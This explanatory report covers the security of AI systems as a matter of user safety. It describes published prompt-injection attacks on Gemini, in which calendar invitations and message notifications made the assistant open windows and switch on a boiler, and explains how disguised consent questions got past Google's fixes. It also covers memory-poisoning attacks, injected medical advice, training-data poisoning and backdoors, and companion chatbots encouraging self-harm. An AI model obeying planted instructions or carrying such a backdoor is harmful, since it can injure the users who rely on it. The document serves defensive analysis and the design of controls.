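# Cybersecurity requirements for AI systems as part of user safety

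## How a security failure in an AI system can harm its user

The cybersecurity of an AI system is its protection against people who want to steal from it, alter it or stop it working. Companies first paid for this protection to guard their trade secrets and avoid ransom demands. But AI systems now also steer cars, suggest treatments, unlock front doors and keep lonely people company, and an attacker who gains control of one can hurt the person relying on it. User safety is the freedom of people who use an AI system, or are near it, from physical and psychological harm. A security control is any technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack. Such controls protect users only from harm caused by attacks, and harm often has other causes.

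### Model error, attack and self-directed misuse

When a chatbot gives a dangerous answer, the transcript alone may not show whether the model made a mistake, a stranger had rewritten its instructions, or the user had spent an hour persuading it to break its rules.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish AI safety, which means avoiding unintended harm, from AI security, which means withstanding deliberate attack. They illustrate the difference with a message m that Alice sends to Bob. To detect errors caused by noise on the line, Alice attaches a checksum, S = CRC(m), a short number computed from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation to see whether it still matches. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who can rewrite the message and compute a new checksum to go with it. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(m,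 k), which nobody can compute without the secret key k. Similarly, an AI model's low error rate on ordinary inputs gives little information about how it will handle inputs designed to make it fail.

Intent doesn't always distinguish safety from security. When users deliberately bypass their own safeguards, there is no outsider to keep out. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) handles this case better by distinguishing the two by scope. Safety belongs to the whole system, including its people and their foreseeable misuse, while security applies at boundaries set by a policy, often around a single component. On this view, security contributes to safety but is not enough to establish it.

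A companion chatbot, a product that people talk to as a friend or partner, can encourage self-harm in each of these ways.

An AI system can harm its user through error alone. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a language model play six characters in suicidal crisis and hold 960 conversations of 20 turns each with publicly available chatbots. A second model then marked harmful behaviour in the replies. The companion products, Replika and three Character.AI personas, showed five or more instances of harmful behaviour in 77% to 93% of conversations. Among general-purpose chatbots, the rate was 82.5% for Grok 4.3, 17% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. These rates are approximate because the study used simulated users and a single automated judge, but the gap is very wide. The experiment involved no attack, so better passwords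 and stronger encryption would not have changed any of the conversations.

An attacker who breaks into the operator's server could change the instructions of a chatbot that handles such conversations well, so that it encourages despair. The user would still see the same name and the same friendly manner. This example is hypothetical, but experts consulted for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) had a related worry, that malign actors could use persona chatbots to push people into things they otherwise wouldn't do. Security controls can directly remedy this kind of attack by keeping the attacker out, flagging the changed instructions and restoring the old ones.

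Finally, users can be harmed when their own conversations weaken a system's safeguards. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer for companies and clinicians, reports OpenAI's finding that safeguards weaken over long conversations, and describes users who slowly persuade a model to drop its rules. Authentication, which checks who is using an account, doesn't prevent this because the user is the account's owner. Some security techniques still apply, such as attacking the safeguards before release to test them and monitoring whole conversations for warning signs. But people who disclose suicidal thoughts expect privacy, which monitoring compromises. The product also has to respond to the user as someone in danger rather than shut them out as an intruder.

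Courts are now hearing arguments about how to distinguish an AI system's error from a user's misuse. In November 2025 OpenAI answered a lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company argued that Raine had broken its terms of use and intentionally worked around the safety filters, and that the model had pointed him to support more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said in a statement quoted by PC Gamer that Raine had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". A mother in a later case, which CBS News covered in *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, also blames the chatbot's design. Whether a failure is classed as error or misuse matters a great deal for liability but less for prevention, because a maker can foresee that users in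 crisis will test the safeguards. Neither side in the Raine case says an intruder was involved.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers use three properties to describe what an attack can damage. Confidentiality means data stays secret from people with no right to it, integrity means data and the system's behaviour stay unaltered, and availability means the system stays usable. Losing any of them can injure a person physically or mentally.

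A breach of confidentiality can lead to physical harm as well as embarrassment. A home assistant may hold the layout of the rooms and the hours when its owner is alone, and a violent former partner who reads those records would know when to find the owner alone. Psychological harm can follow even more directly, because people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. Makers of AI toys have already left children's conversations open to outsiders. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) describes how a compromised agent (an AI system that acts on a user's behalf) could analyse what the user types over many sessions and assemble a psychological profile. Such a profile would be far more useful to a blackmailer or fraudster than any single message.

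Loss of integrity can cause physical harm. In the most familiar example, which Lin and colleagues also use, an attacker hijacks a self-driving car and it crashes. Researchers have also used a calendar invitation to take over smart home devices. Loss of integrity can cause psychological harm too. The agent survey describes a hijacked assistant that simulates empathy to build rapport, then feeds its user misinformation tailored to that user's profile. Stolen data makes this manipulation more precise, so a data breach can make a later hijacking more harmful.

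Availability matters when people rely on software to monitor something they no longer watch themselves. If a person with diabetes relies on software to warn of low blood sugar overnight, an attacker who takes the service offline prevents the warning. An attacker could also lock someone out of a companion they have talked to daily for two years and demand payment to restore access. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes a crueller hypothetical form of extortion, in which criminals copy a person's companion and threaten to torture the copies. Preventing this requires confidentiality controls, because the criminals must first steal a copy. The scenario is based on what software makes possible. The paper also refers to a work of fiction by Ted Chiang, but doesn't report actual victims.

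### Where an attacker can act

Some attacks happen long before the user starts using the system. In data poisoning, an attacker plants false or malicious material in a model's training data, which often comes from sources the model's maker does not control. Poisoning may make the model worse in general. It may also install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so the model still passes ordinary tests. In model tampering, an attacker changes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. The attacker can do this without touching the training data, by overwriting the weights in storage or passing off an altered copy as the original.

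The operator adds a system prompt, the standing instructions that set the model's tone and rules. It is usually a short text, and anyone with permission to edit it can change every user's conversation at once.

Once an AI system is running, attackers can manipulate it through the content it reads. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misread it, such as a road sign with markings that cause a car's vision system to mistake it for a different sign. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text the system will read, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them as if they came from the user. This weakness is hard to remove because a language model receives both its instructions and the content it reads as text through the same channel.

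Many assistants also keep a memory of earlier conversations. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) tested attacks in which the attacker first gets harmless-looking background facts into that memory and later makes a harmful request that fits them. The attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time on average when the assistant had no memory, and between 18% and 25% of the time when it did. The attacker needed only ordinary conversation with the assistant, not access to its code or weights.

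The damage a misled model can do depends on the tools it is connected to. A model that can open doors, send money or move a robot arm can cause harm directly, while a chatbot that can only write text can cause harm only through how its reader responds.

The remaining places an attacker can target are familiar from ordinary computing. Accounts and cloud services hold the recordings, the settings and often the remote controls, and an attacker with a stolen password or access to an unprotected server may not need to fool the model. Firmware, the software built into a device, runs its motors, cameras and radios, and an attacker can replace it with a fake update. Someone standing next to the hardware can reach its ports and sensors, which matters more for a toy or a delivery robot than for a computer in a locked building.

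### The main families of controls

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from one of Europe's official standards bodies, sets out 13 principles that cover a system's whole life, from design through development, deployment and maintenance to the disposal of data and models. It covers every stage because AI systems can be attacked at many points, and very few controls work at more than two or three of them.

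| Attack point | Typical controls |
|---|---|
| Training data | Records of where data came from; searches for planted material |
| Model weights | Digital signatures; tight limits on who can replace files |
| System prompt | Restricted editing; a log of changes |
| Content read at run time | Sanitisation; filters; human confirmation of risky actions |
| Memory | Limits on what the system stores; a way to inspect and delete entries |
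| Connected tools | Least privilege; human confirmation of risky actions |
| Accounts and cloud services | Authentication and authorisation; encryption; monitoring |
| Device firmware | Signed updates; a check of the software at start-up |
| Hardware | Closed ports; mechanical limits on speed and force |

Authentication checks who is making a request, and authorisation checks what that party is allowed to do. Systems often have authentication but lack proper authorisation, so any customer with a valid login can open another customer's records. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid digital signature for a file, so a device can refuse weights or firmware that lack one. Sanitisation means cleaning and checking data before a system uses it.

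Least privilege means giving a system or a person only the permissions the task needs. It may be the most valuable control for AI because it still works after an attacker has fooled the model. For example, an assistant that summarises email doesn't need permission to unlock the front door. Without that permission, a hidden instruction to unlock the door fails, however persuasive it is.

### How a threat analysis works

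No maker can apply every control everywhere at full strength, so makers use a threat analysis to decide where to focus their effort. For example, an assistant on an elderly man's bedside table might read his email aloud, remind him to take his medicines and unlock the front door for a carer.

The analysts first list the assets, the things worth protecting: the medicine schedule, the lock and the recordings of his voice. Next they write a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they can reach and what they want. A burglar wants the door open, a resentful relative may want to frighten the man, and a criminal group abroad wants anything it can sell. For each asset, the analysts ask what would happen to the man if it lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability, then trace how an attacker could cause that loss.

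The analysts rate each attack route for feasibility and severity. Feasibility depends on the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attack requires, and severity is the harm it would do if it succeeded. An email with hidden instructions to unlock the door rates high on both, since anyone can send an email and a burglar may be waiting outside. Opening the device's case and replacing its firmware could do just as much harm, but it requires an hour at the bedside with tools, so the email takes priority. The maker might respond by having the door open only after the carer confirms on her own phone, and the analysts would then rate the route again. Somebody has to decide whether to accept the residual risk, which here might be that a tired carer taps "yes" without looking.

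These ratings are judgements. Attackers read about defences and change their plans, so the feasibility of an attack can't be measured like the failure rate of a pump. Severity is easier to grade for physical harm than for psychological harm. Doctors have scales for a broken hip, but there is no agreed equivalent for a month of dread after a stranger spoke through the user's bedside speaker.

Feasibility ratings also go out of date, as attacks in autumn 2026 showed. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Its officials had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Attackers were running software built for authorised security testing, in which an AI model carries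 out the steps of a break-in, on cheap open models or through illegally resold access. Johnson also describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, where an AI agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

The attacks exploited old weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that AI tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, only speed, thoroughness and low cost, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This is encouraging for accounts and cloud services, because the incidents involved organisations' internet-facing systems, but it gives no such assurance about poisoned data or prompt injection. Any analysis that rated an attack unlikely because it would take a skilled person several weeks now needs to be redone.

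### Tests, audits, certificates and approvals

A company may choose sensible security controls but build them badly. People outside the company can discover this through several methods, whose names are easy to confuse.

In a test, someone attacks the bedside assistant or puts it in a difficult situation, and records what it does. Anyone with access can run one. Liao and colleagues, for example, needed no cooperation from the chatbot makers. The results cover only the attacks that the testers thought of.

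An audit compares what an organisation does with a written list of requirements. The auditor reads change logs, questions engineers and asks for proof that former employees' passwords no longer work. The auditor may use test results without attacking the product. An audit can also find bad habits that would not show up in a test for months.

A certification body, normally independent of the maker, issues a certificate attesting that something meets a named standard, usually for a fixed period. It helps to check what was certified, because a certificate for a company's security management covers how the company works, and the assessment may never have included the AI assistant in a user's home.

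Approval is a legally binding decision by a public authority to let a product be sold or used. The authority can refuse approval and can often withdraw it later. It may rely on tests, audits and certificates, or on the maker's own documents. Instead of advance approval, some laws require a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets requirements set by law or standards. For many products, the maker may carry out this assessment alone.

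All of this evidence goes out of date, and evidence about AI products does so quickly. Liao and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of chatbots between May and July 2026, because companion apps and their underlying models change without public version numbers. A buyer in December has no simple way to tell whether the product on sale is still the one the researchers tested.

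## A calendar invitation that controlled a smart home

Researchers have attacked a real product in much the same way as the invented bedside assistant that unlocks a door because of an email. In February 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair told Google that a calendar invitation could make Gemini, its AI assistant, switch on a boiler and open the windows in a user's home. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes 14 attacks of this kind on Gemini's web, mobile and voice versions. The researchers experimented only on their own accounts, but an attacker would have needed just a laptop and the victim's email address.

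### How a meeting title switched on a boiler

Gemini divides its work among several agents. A central language model, the orchestrator, responds to the user, makes a plan and assigns tasks. The calendar agent can read and change appointments, and the home agent can operate devices connected to Google Home. Google let only the orchestrator start other agents, and it kept each agent's working text private. A malicious calendar entry therefore couldn't start the home agent directly.

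The calendar agent still had to report back to the orchestrator. When the user asked about upcoming events, it passed on a list that included an invitation from the attacker, whose title was a command to switch on the boiler after the user's next polite reply. When the user thanked Gemini, the orchestrator started the home agent. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had already published this way of delaying an action. The attack got past Google's barriers because the orchestrator was allowed to start the home agent and nothing checked where the command had come from.

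The orchestrator followed the title of the stranger's invitation because it received Google's standing instructions, the user's question and that title as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments a language model processes). It computed its reply from the whole sequence. Developers can label outside text, but the labels are also text, so an attacker can imitate them. Developers can also train a model to give outside text less weight, which makes it less likely to obey a planted command but doesn't rule it out. The model can't ignore outside text entirely, because an assistant has to use what an email says to book the meeting it proposes.

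In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) compares the problem to SQL injection, an older attack in which a website runs text typed by a visitor as a database command. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", knew of no reliable way to separate instructions from untrusted text inside a language model.

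The boiler came on because the user had connected it to Gemini, and Gemini kept that permission while doing a task that needed only the calendar. On Android phones, Gemini could also open other apps, so the researchers could start a Zoom call that streamed the user's video. Willison (2024) quotes Google's documentation, which ruled out some actions on locks, doors, cameras and gates but allowed control of heating and window coverings. The researchers still opened a connected window, which could let in a burglar much as an unlocked door would.

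### Fourteen attacks and their ratings

Nassi and colleagues rated each attack with a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They graded its impact on the user's money, daily life, safety and privacy, from negligible to critical, and kept the highest of the four grades. For likelihood they scored six factors from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker, and took the average. Under their definitions, the boiler attack scores 3 for equipment (a laptop), 2 for expertise (a computing graduate), 3 for opportunity (any time), 2 for knowledge (an email address), 3 for preparation (under a day) and 2 for user interaction (a routine question):

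(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

Anything 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". A grid then combines likelihood and impact into a risk rating. The last column of this table gives their estimate of the risk after a maker adds a set of defences.

| Attack | Rating | Estimate with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user | Critical | Medium |
| Opening windows | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing emails | Critical | Medium |
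| A worm that spreads through the victim's contacts | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details | Very high | Medium |
| Phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Verbal abuse | High | Low |
| Switching on the boiler | High | Low |
| Switching lights on or off | High | Low |
| Locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam | Medium | Very low |
| Deleting or adding appointments | Medium | Very low |
| Downloading a file to the phone | Medium | Very low |
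| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats rate high or critical, but 10 of 14 is 71%. The difference may come from video streaming, which they did both by invitation and by email. Counting these separately gives 11 of 15. They describe new experiments for 11 of the 14 threats, but they infer phishing from the spam experiment and the worm from the email theft, and they take disinformation from Rehberger's earlier work.

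The headline figure is a poor guide to user safety because privacy accounts for most of the top ratings. Streaming video, for example, is rated critical for privacy but negligible for safety. Opening the windows is rated severe for safety. The safety scale also counts mental harm, so verbal abuse is rated moderate, the same as a stranger switching on the boiler. No attack reached the top safety grade, which is reserved for threats to life, such as hijacking a moving car.

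The estimates in the last column assume that an attacker facing all the defences would need expert skills, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and months of preparation. The scores for these requirements average 7/6, or 1.17, just under the 1.2 cutoff for "unlikely". If the attacker could prepare in under a month, the average would rise to 1.33 and the rating for the windows would return to "high". Nobody tested the defended system to see which rating is right. Gemini also already had versions of two of the proposed defences, the private working text and the ban on agents starting each other, and the invitation got past both.

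### What Google changed, and what each control costs

In a statement that Nassi and colleagues print, Google lists its fixes as broader user confirmations, stricter handling of web links and better classifiers (models trained to recognise planted instructions). Google checked these fixes itself by rerunning the researchers' attacks with many variations.

Requiring confirmation would have stopped the boiler attack at the last step if the user had read the question and said no. It would also add a step to every legitimate request, making the assistant less useful to someone whose hands are busy.

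Filters apply fixed rules to text going in or out. Nassi and colleagues suggest a list of offensive words and a search for the special character used to call an agent. Such rules take little computing power and persuasion doesn't work on them, but reworded attacks may get past them, and they can also block innocent messages. Classifiers handle new wording better, but they still make mistakes, and attackers can keep trying until they find one. Willison objects that catching 99% of attacks is "a failing grade" in security, because the attacker's whole job is to find the other 1%.

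The researchers also propose running each request twice, once with the outside content and once without, and asking the user to confirm if the resulting actions differ. In the boiler attack, only the run with the calendar would switch the boiler on. But this takes extra computing, and the two runs will also differ whenever the user wants the assistant to act on an email.

Cutting permissions is the simplest control. Disconnecting Google Home from Gemini prevents a calendar invitation from controlling the boiler, but it also prevents the user from asking Gemini to warm the house. Users can also stop strangers' invitations from appearing in their calendars automatically. Google warns that one such setting may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts, and it would not block invitations from a former partner who already counts as a known sender. Nassi and colleagues recommend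 minimal permissions but leave them out of their risk estimate, because most users aren't security experts and shouldn't have to make up for a weakness in the product.

If all of this fails, a countdown with a cancel button or a notice that the boiler is on lets the user stop or undo the action. This works much less well for someone abroad than for someone at home.

### Attacks after the fixes

By August 2025 SafeBreach, the security company where Yair worked, had regained control of the home devices. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how instructions planted in an ordinary WhatsApp, Slack or SMS notification could reach Gemini when the user asked its voice assistant to read the notification aloud. Google's fixes had blocked every attempt to use the original delaying trick. By trial and error, the researcher worked out that Gemini now seemed to check whether the user's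 "yes" made sense as an answer to its last question. So the new attack made Gemini ask a harmless question and also ask for permission in a form the user wouldn't take in. The user answered the harmless question, and Gemini treated the answer as consent to open the window.

The method also worked on lights and the boiler. It could plant false entries in Gemini's long-term memory and set up recurring actions, which the calendar attack had failed to do. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* describes driving as a particular concern because a driver relies on the voice alone. SafeBreach reported the attacks to Google on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed on 14 November that an improved classifier blocked them.

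This counts against the optimistic estimates in the table. Google's defences weren't identical to the set that Nassi and colleagues had rated, but the researcher who got past them had worked them out from outside, by watching how Gemini responded.

Calendar invitations remained a security risk. In January 2026, Miggo Security disclosed that instructions in an invitation's description could make Gemini reveal private meeting data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). Google had fixed the flaw by then, as the OECD's *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposes Private Calendar Data* (2026) also reports.

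Researchers staged all of these attacks as demonstrations, and no burglary or injury has been publicly traced to one. In August 2025 Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* described such attacks as "exceedingly rare". Google has since searched the public web for planted instructions. SecurityWeek reports that Google found pranks, attempts to improve search rankings and text meant to keep AI agents away, along with some malicious attacks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the search covers 2 to 3 billion pages a month, excluding social media, and that the security company Forcepoint also found real attacks on websites. But a search of public pages doesn't cover private calendars or messages, which a jealous former partner would use.

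### Keeping strangers' text away from decisions

A designer can build the assistant so that outside text never reaches the part that chooses actions, instead of trying to spot malicious text. Willison proposed a version of this with two language models in 2023. A privileged model plans and can use tools. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the outside text so that the privileged model never sees it.

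That split leaves a gap. If the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in some meeting notes, a planted instruction can make it return the attacker's address. The plan is still correct, but the document goes to the wrong person. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (short for Capabilities for Machine Learning), published in 2025, closes the gap by tracking where every piece of data came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that CaMeL attaches a tag to each value, recording its sources and who may read it. The boiler attack would go like this:

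1. The user asks about this week's events. The planning model sees that question and a description of the available tools, but nothing from the calendar.
2. It writes a short program that fetches the events, has the quarantined model summarise them and shows the summary to the user. The program doesn't mention the boiler, because the user didn't.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the events and tags the stranger's title as untrusted.
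4. The quarantined model reads the title, and the command may well fool it. But it can only return text, which the interpreter stores with the same tag.
5. The interpreter displays the summary and the program ends. The boiler is still off.
6. The user says thanks. The planning model receives this as a new request and finds nothing to do.

The last step is safe only if the planning model can't see the earlier summary, because the original attack struck at this step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) warns about conversation history for the same reason.

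Now suppose the user asks Gemini to switch the boiler on an hour before the first meeting. This time the program includes a boiler command, and its timing depends on the calendar, so a false invitation could switch the boiler on at three in the morning. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter applies a policy, a small piece of code that allows or refuses the action based on what it is and the tags on its data. Here the policy could refuse any time taken from a stranger's invitation, or ask the user first. Somebody has to write these policies and keep them up to date. Nikolaou and colleagues also check the whole program before it runs, and block it if any path through it leads to a risky action without prior approval. Their method simplifies loops, so it may also reject some safe programs.

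CaMeL makes assistants less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave teams of agents 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using five language models. Putting CaMeL on every agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because CaMeL has to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary assistant that finds a meeting has moved to another city can look up trains, but CaMeL can do so only if its plan allowed for that possibility.

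Other tests show a larger drop in completed tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), no attack on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. The extra computing is a smaller burden. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design for agents that operate a computer screen, which added 1.88 times the tokens that an unprotected agent used.

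The design can also fail when the user tells the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a test of CaMeL on such a task, run without its policies. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file contained, and two attacks succeeded. Tracking where the text came from can't settle such a case, because the user has chosen to let the text control the assistant. CaMeL's threat model excludes such cases.

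Running CaMeL separately in each agent does not fully protect a system like Gemini, which has an orchestrator and several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with this protection, and a planted instruction still made it email private data to an outsider. The orchestrator had copied text from a database into its request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. In a home, a poisoned calendar summary could reach the home agent the same way. Their fix sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains outside data. This lowered scores on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

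### Whether limiting the damage is enough

Few specialists expect anyone to remove prompt injection completely. In December 2025 the NCSC warned that it may never be fully preventable, and OpenAI compared it to scams, which persist despite people's defenses. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the paper that introduced CaMeL, says the problem is not solved. SafeBreach similarly argues that as long as one model takes in both the system's instructions and everyone else's text, an attacker only has to look legitimate enough.

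The reply is to apply least privilege, because a hijacked assistant can't open a window it has no permission to control. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues openly accept that this limits what an agent can do. The designs in their *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), which Willison quotes, deliberately stop it from taking on arbitrary tasks. This reply is largely convincing for physical harm. The two views don't really conflict, because one concerns the model and the other the equipment around it. But many makers will want the assistant to open windows when its owner asks, and then the protection often depends on the owner confirming the action.

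People who see too many requests for approval stop reading them. The CaMeL paper lists this fatigue among the system's limits, and Willison points out that Troy Hunt, a well-known security expert, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. In the notification attack, the user answered carefully but had been asked the wrong question. This is more troubling because the attack would work even on someone fully alert.

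Both problems have partial remedies. Fixed software, rather than the language model, could write the question, include the device's name, and show the question on a screen that no message can alter. This would have defeated the notification attack, but a driver would have to look at the screen or wait. Tracking where data came from can also reduce the number of questions, because the assistant need not ask when the command came from the user alone and no stranger's data affects it. The user is then more likely to pay attention to the few questions that remain.

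Harmful speech is harder to prevent because it requires only the ability to reply to the user, which every assistant has. In the verbal abuse experiment, Google Assistant answered a question about meetings by reading out an invented diagnosis and then telling the user to die. Removing its access to the boiler, windows and camera would not have prevented this. CaMeL would help a little, because its planning model would not see the injected text, so the abuse shouldn't carry over into later replies. But the quarantined model could still include the abuse in its summary, which the interpreter would pass on to the user.

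Designers can narrow this opening by letting the quarantined model return only certain kinds of data. A field that accepts only a time of day, for example, can't contain an insult. But titles and messages have to stay as free text, or the assistant can't read them out. A filter for offensive words would catch the crudest abuse but miss a calmly worded false diagnosis, which could do more harm, especially in a medical chat.

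The notification attack also made Gemini attribute invented messages to the user's real contacts. The assistant could prevent this by taking each sender's name from the messaging app's records, never from text a model has written. It could also name the sender before reading each message. A cruel message would still hurt, but the user would know it came from a stranger.

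## Altered medical advice: attacks on prompts, training data and model weights

An AI assistant can injure someone through medical advice alone, without controlling a boiler or a window. If it recommends the wrong drug, or tells a person having a heart attack to lie down, the user may follow the advice. Researchers have produced dangerous advice by attacking the message on its way to the model, the data used to train the model, or the weights it runs on. The user sees a similarly calm and confident answer in each case, but each attack calls for different controls.

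### Messages altered before they reach the model

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, December 2025) tested whether hidden text added to a patient's message could make a model recommend an unsafe treatment. The researchers, from Asan Medical Center in Seoul and other Korean institutions, wrote 12 scenarios, such as a pregnant patient with nausea, and turned each into a six-turn conversation. The patient asked for a treatment in the third turn, and the researchers' software added the hidden text to that request before the model received it. In the milder scenarios, the text promoted a product that might plausibly suit the patient. In the most dangerous ones, it cited invented studies or guidelines in favour of a harmful drug. The attack succeeded if the model recommended the unsafe treatment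 in the fourth turn.

The main test used three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each model went through each of the 12 scenarios three times with the attack and three times without it, for a total of 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls. The attack succeeded in 102 of the 108 conversations (94.4%). It worked every time on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, and 30 times out of 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. Four of the controls (3.7%) contained an unsafe recommendation, so the attack caused nearly all of the bad advice.

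The 94.4% success rate covers harms of very different severity. In 45 of the attacked conversations, the hidden text promoted red ginseng, a herbal supplement, and the attack succeeded every time. In the other 63, it succeeded 57 times (90.5%).

The paper also gives a rate of 91.7% (33 of 36) for scenarios of extremely high harm, such as recommending thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. But it lists five scenarios in that class, which makes 45 conversations. Three of the six failed attacks involved thalidomide, and the other three involved opioids for a cough or flu, which the paper classes as high harm. The paper appears to have swapped the labels for high and extremely high harm. If so, the attack succeeded in 42 of 45 conversations with extremely high harm (93.3%), close to the published rate, and in 33 of 36 with high harm (91.7%).

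The patient asked about safety in the fifth turn, but the chatbot still gave the unsafe advice in the sixth turn of 75 of the 108 attacked conversations (69.4%). Asking the chatbot to check itself is therefore a weak safeguard.

In October 2025 the researchers ran a separate test on three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that intercepted the first message of the thalidomide scenario and added hidden instructions. The attack worked in all five runs on GPT-5 and on Gemini, and in four of five on Claude. None of the 15 controls produced the recommendation. Five runs per model are very few, since an attack that works 55% of the time would succeed in all five runs in about one in 20 sets of five. The researchers had also refined the attack since testing the older Claude 3 Haiku, which refused thalidomide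 all three times, so the results don't show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was weaker.

All six models are now outdated, so these percentages are a poor guide to chatbots on sale in December 2026. Lee and colleagues warn that updates may change the results. They say US and European medical rules don't require adversarial testing, and they want regulators to require it.

The browser attack is also an odd test of models, because someone who can rewrite the patient's question inside the browser can usually rewrite the answer on the screen too, without involving the model. Even a model that resisted every injection wouldn't protect that patient. The results matter more when an attacker controls only a document the assistant reads, such as a web page or a referral letter. Lee and colleagues plausibly argue that the danger extends to such cases, but they put the injected text in the user's own message,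 which the model is supposed to follow.

The controls for this attack protect the path between the user and the model. An encrypted connection prevents anyone on the network, such as the owner of a rogue Wi-Fi hotspot, from reading or changing the message. It doesn't stop a malicious browser extension, which can change the message before the browser encrypts it. Preventing that requires trusted software on the patient's device, such as an app whose signature the operating system checks, or a browser that limits what extensions can read and change. A hospital can enforce this on its own computers, but a patient at home may have extensions they installed years ago and forgot about. CaMeL's method of tracking where text came from wouldn't help here, because the altered message appears to come from the user.

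### Misinformation in the training data

An attacker can poison a model's training data without access to the patient's device or the hospital's servers. In January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, published a simulation of such an attack in *Nature Medicine*. They planted medical misinformation in the Pile, a large public dataset for training language models. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, corrupting 0.001% of the data increased harmful answers by 4.8%. The poisoning did not change the models' scores on standard language benchmarks.

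The 4.8% increase and the 94.4% in the Korean study measure different things. The altered messages in the Korean study produced one chosen piece of advice in one conversation, while poisoned data could affect anyone who asks about the topic for as long as the model stays in use. However, the NYU researchers measured the increase with prompts designed to bring out harmful answers, so the effect on ordinary questions may be smaller.

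Benchmarks can miss this kind of damage because they average over many questions. If the false claims concern a topic that makes up 1% of a benchmark, and the model gets an additional 10% of the questions on that topic wrong, its score falls by 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to raise suspicion. To detect the poisoning, a tester has to ask about the affected topic, which only the attacker knows.

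Later work suggests that the amount of poison an attacker needs may be better measured as a number of documents than as a percentage of the training data. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* describes an October 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish whenever a user typed a certain phrase. A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked for every size of model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models usually learn from more text, so the share an attacker has to corrupt shrinks as models grow. In a collection of a billion documents, 0.001% would be 10,000 documents, while 250 documents would be 0.000025%.

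This doesn't show that 250 documents could corrupt a model's medical advice. Training a model to produce gibberish after a rare phrase is probably much easier than training it to repeat a false claim in ordinary conversation, and many models in use are far larger than 13 billion parameters. A backdoor also harms only users whose conversations contain the trigger, though if the model plans a robot's movements, triggering it once could injure someone.

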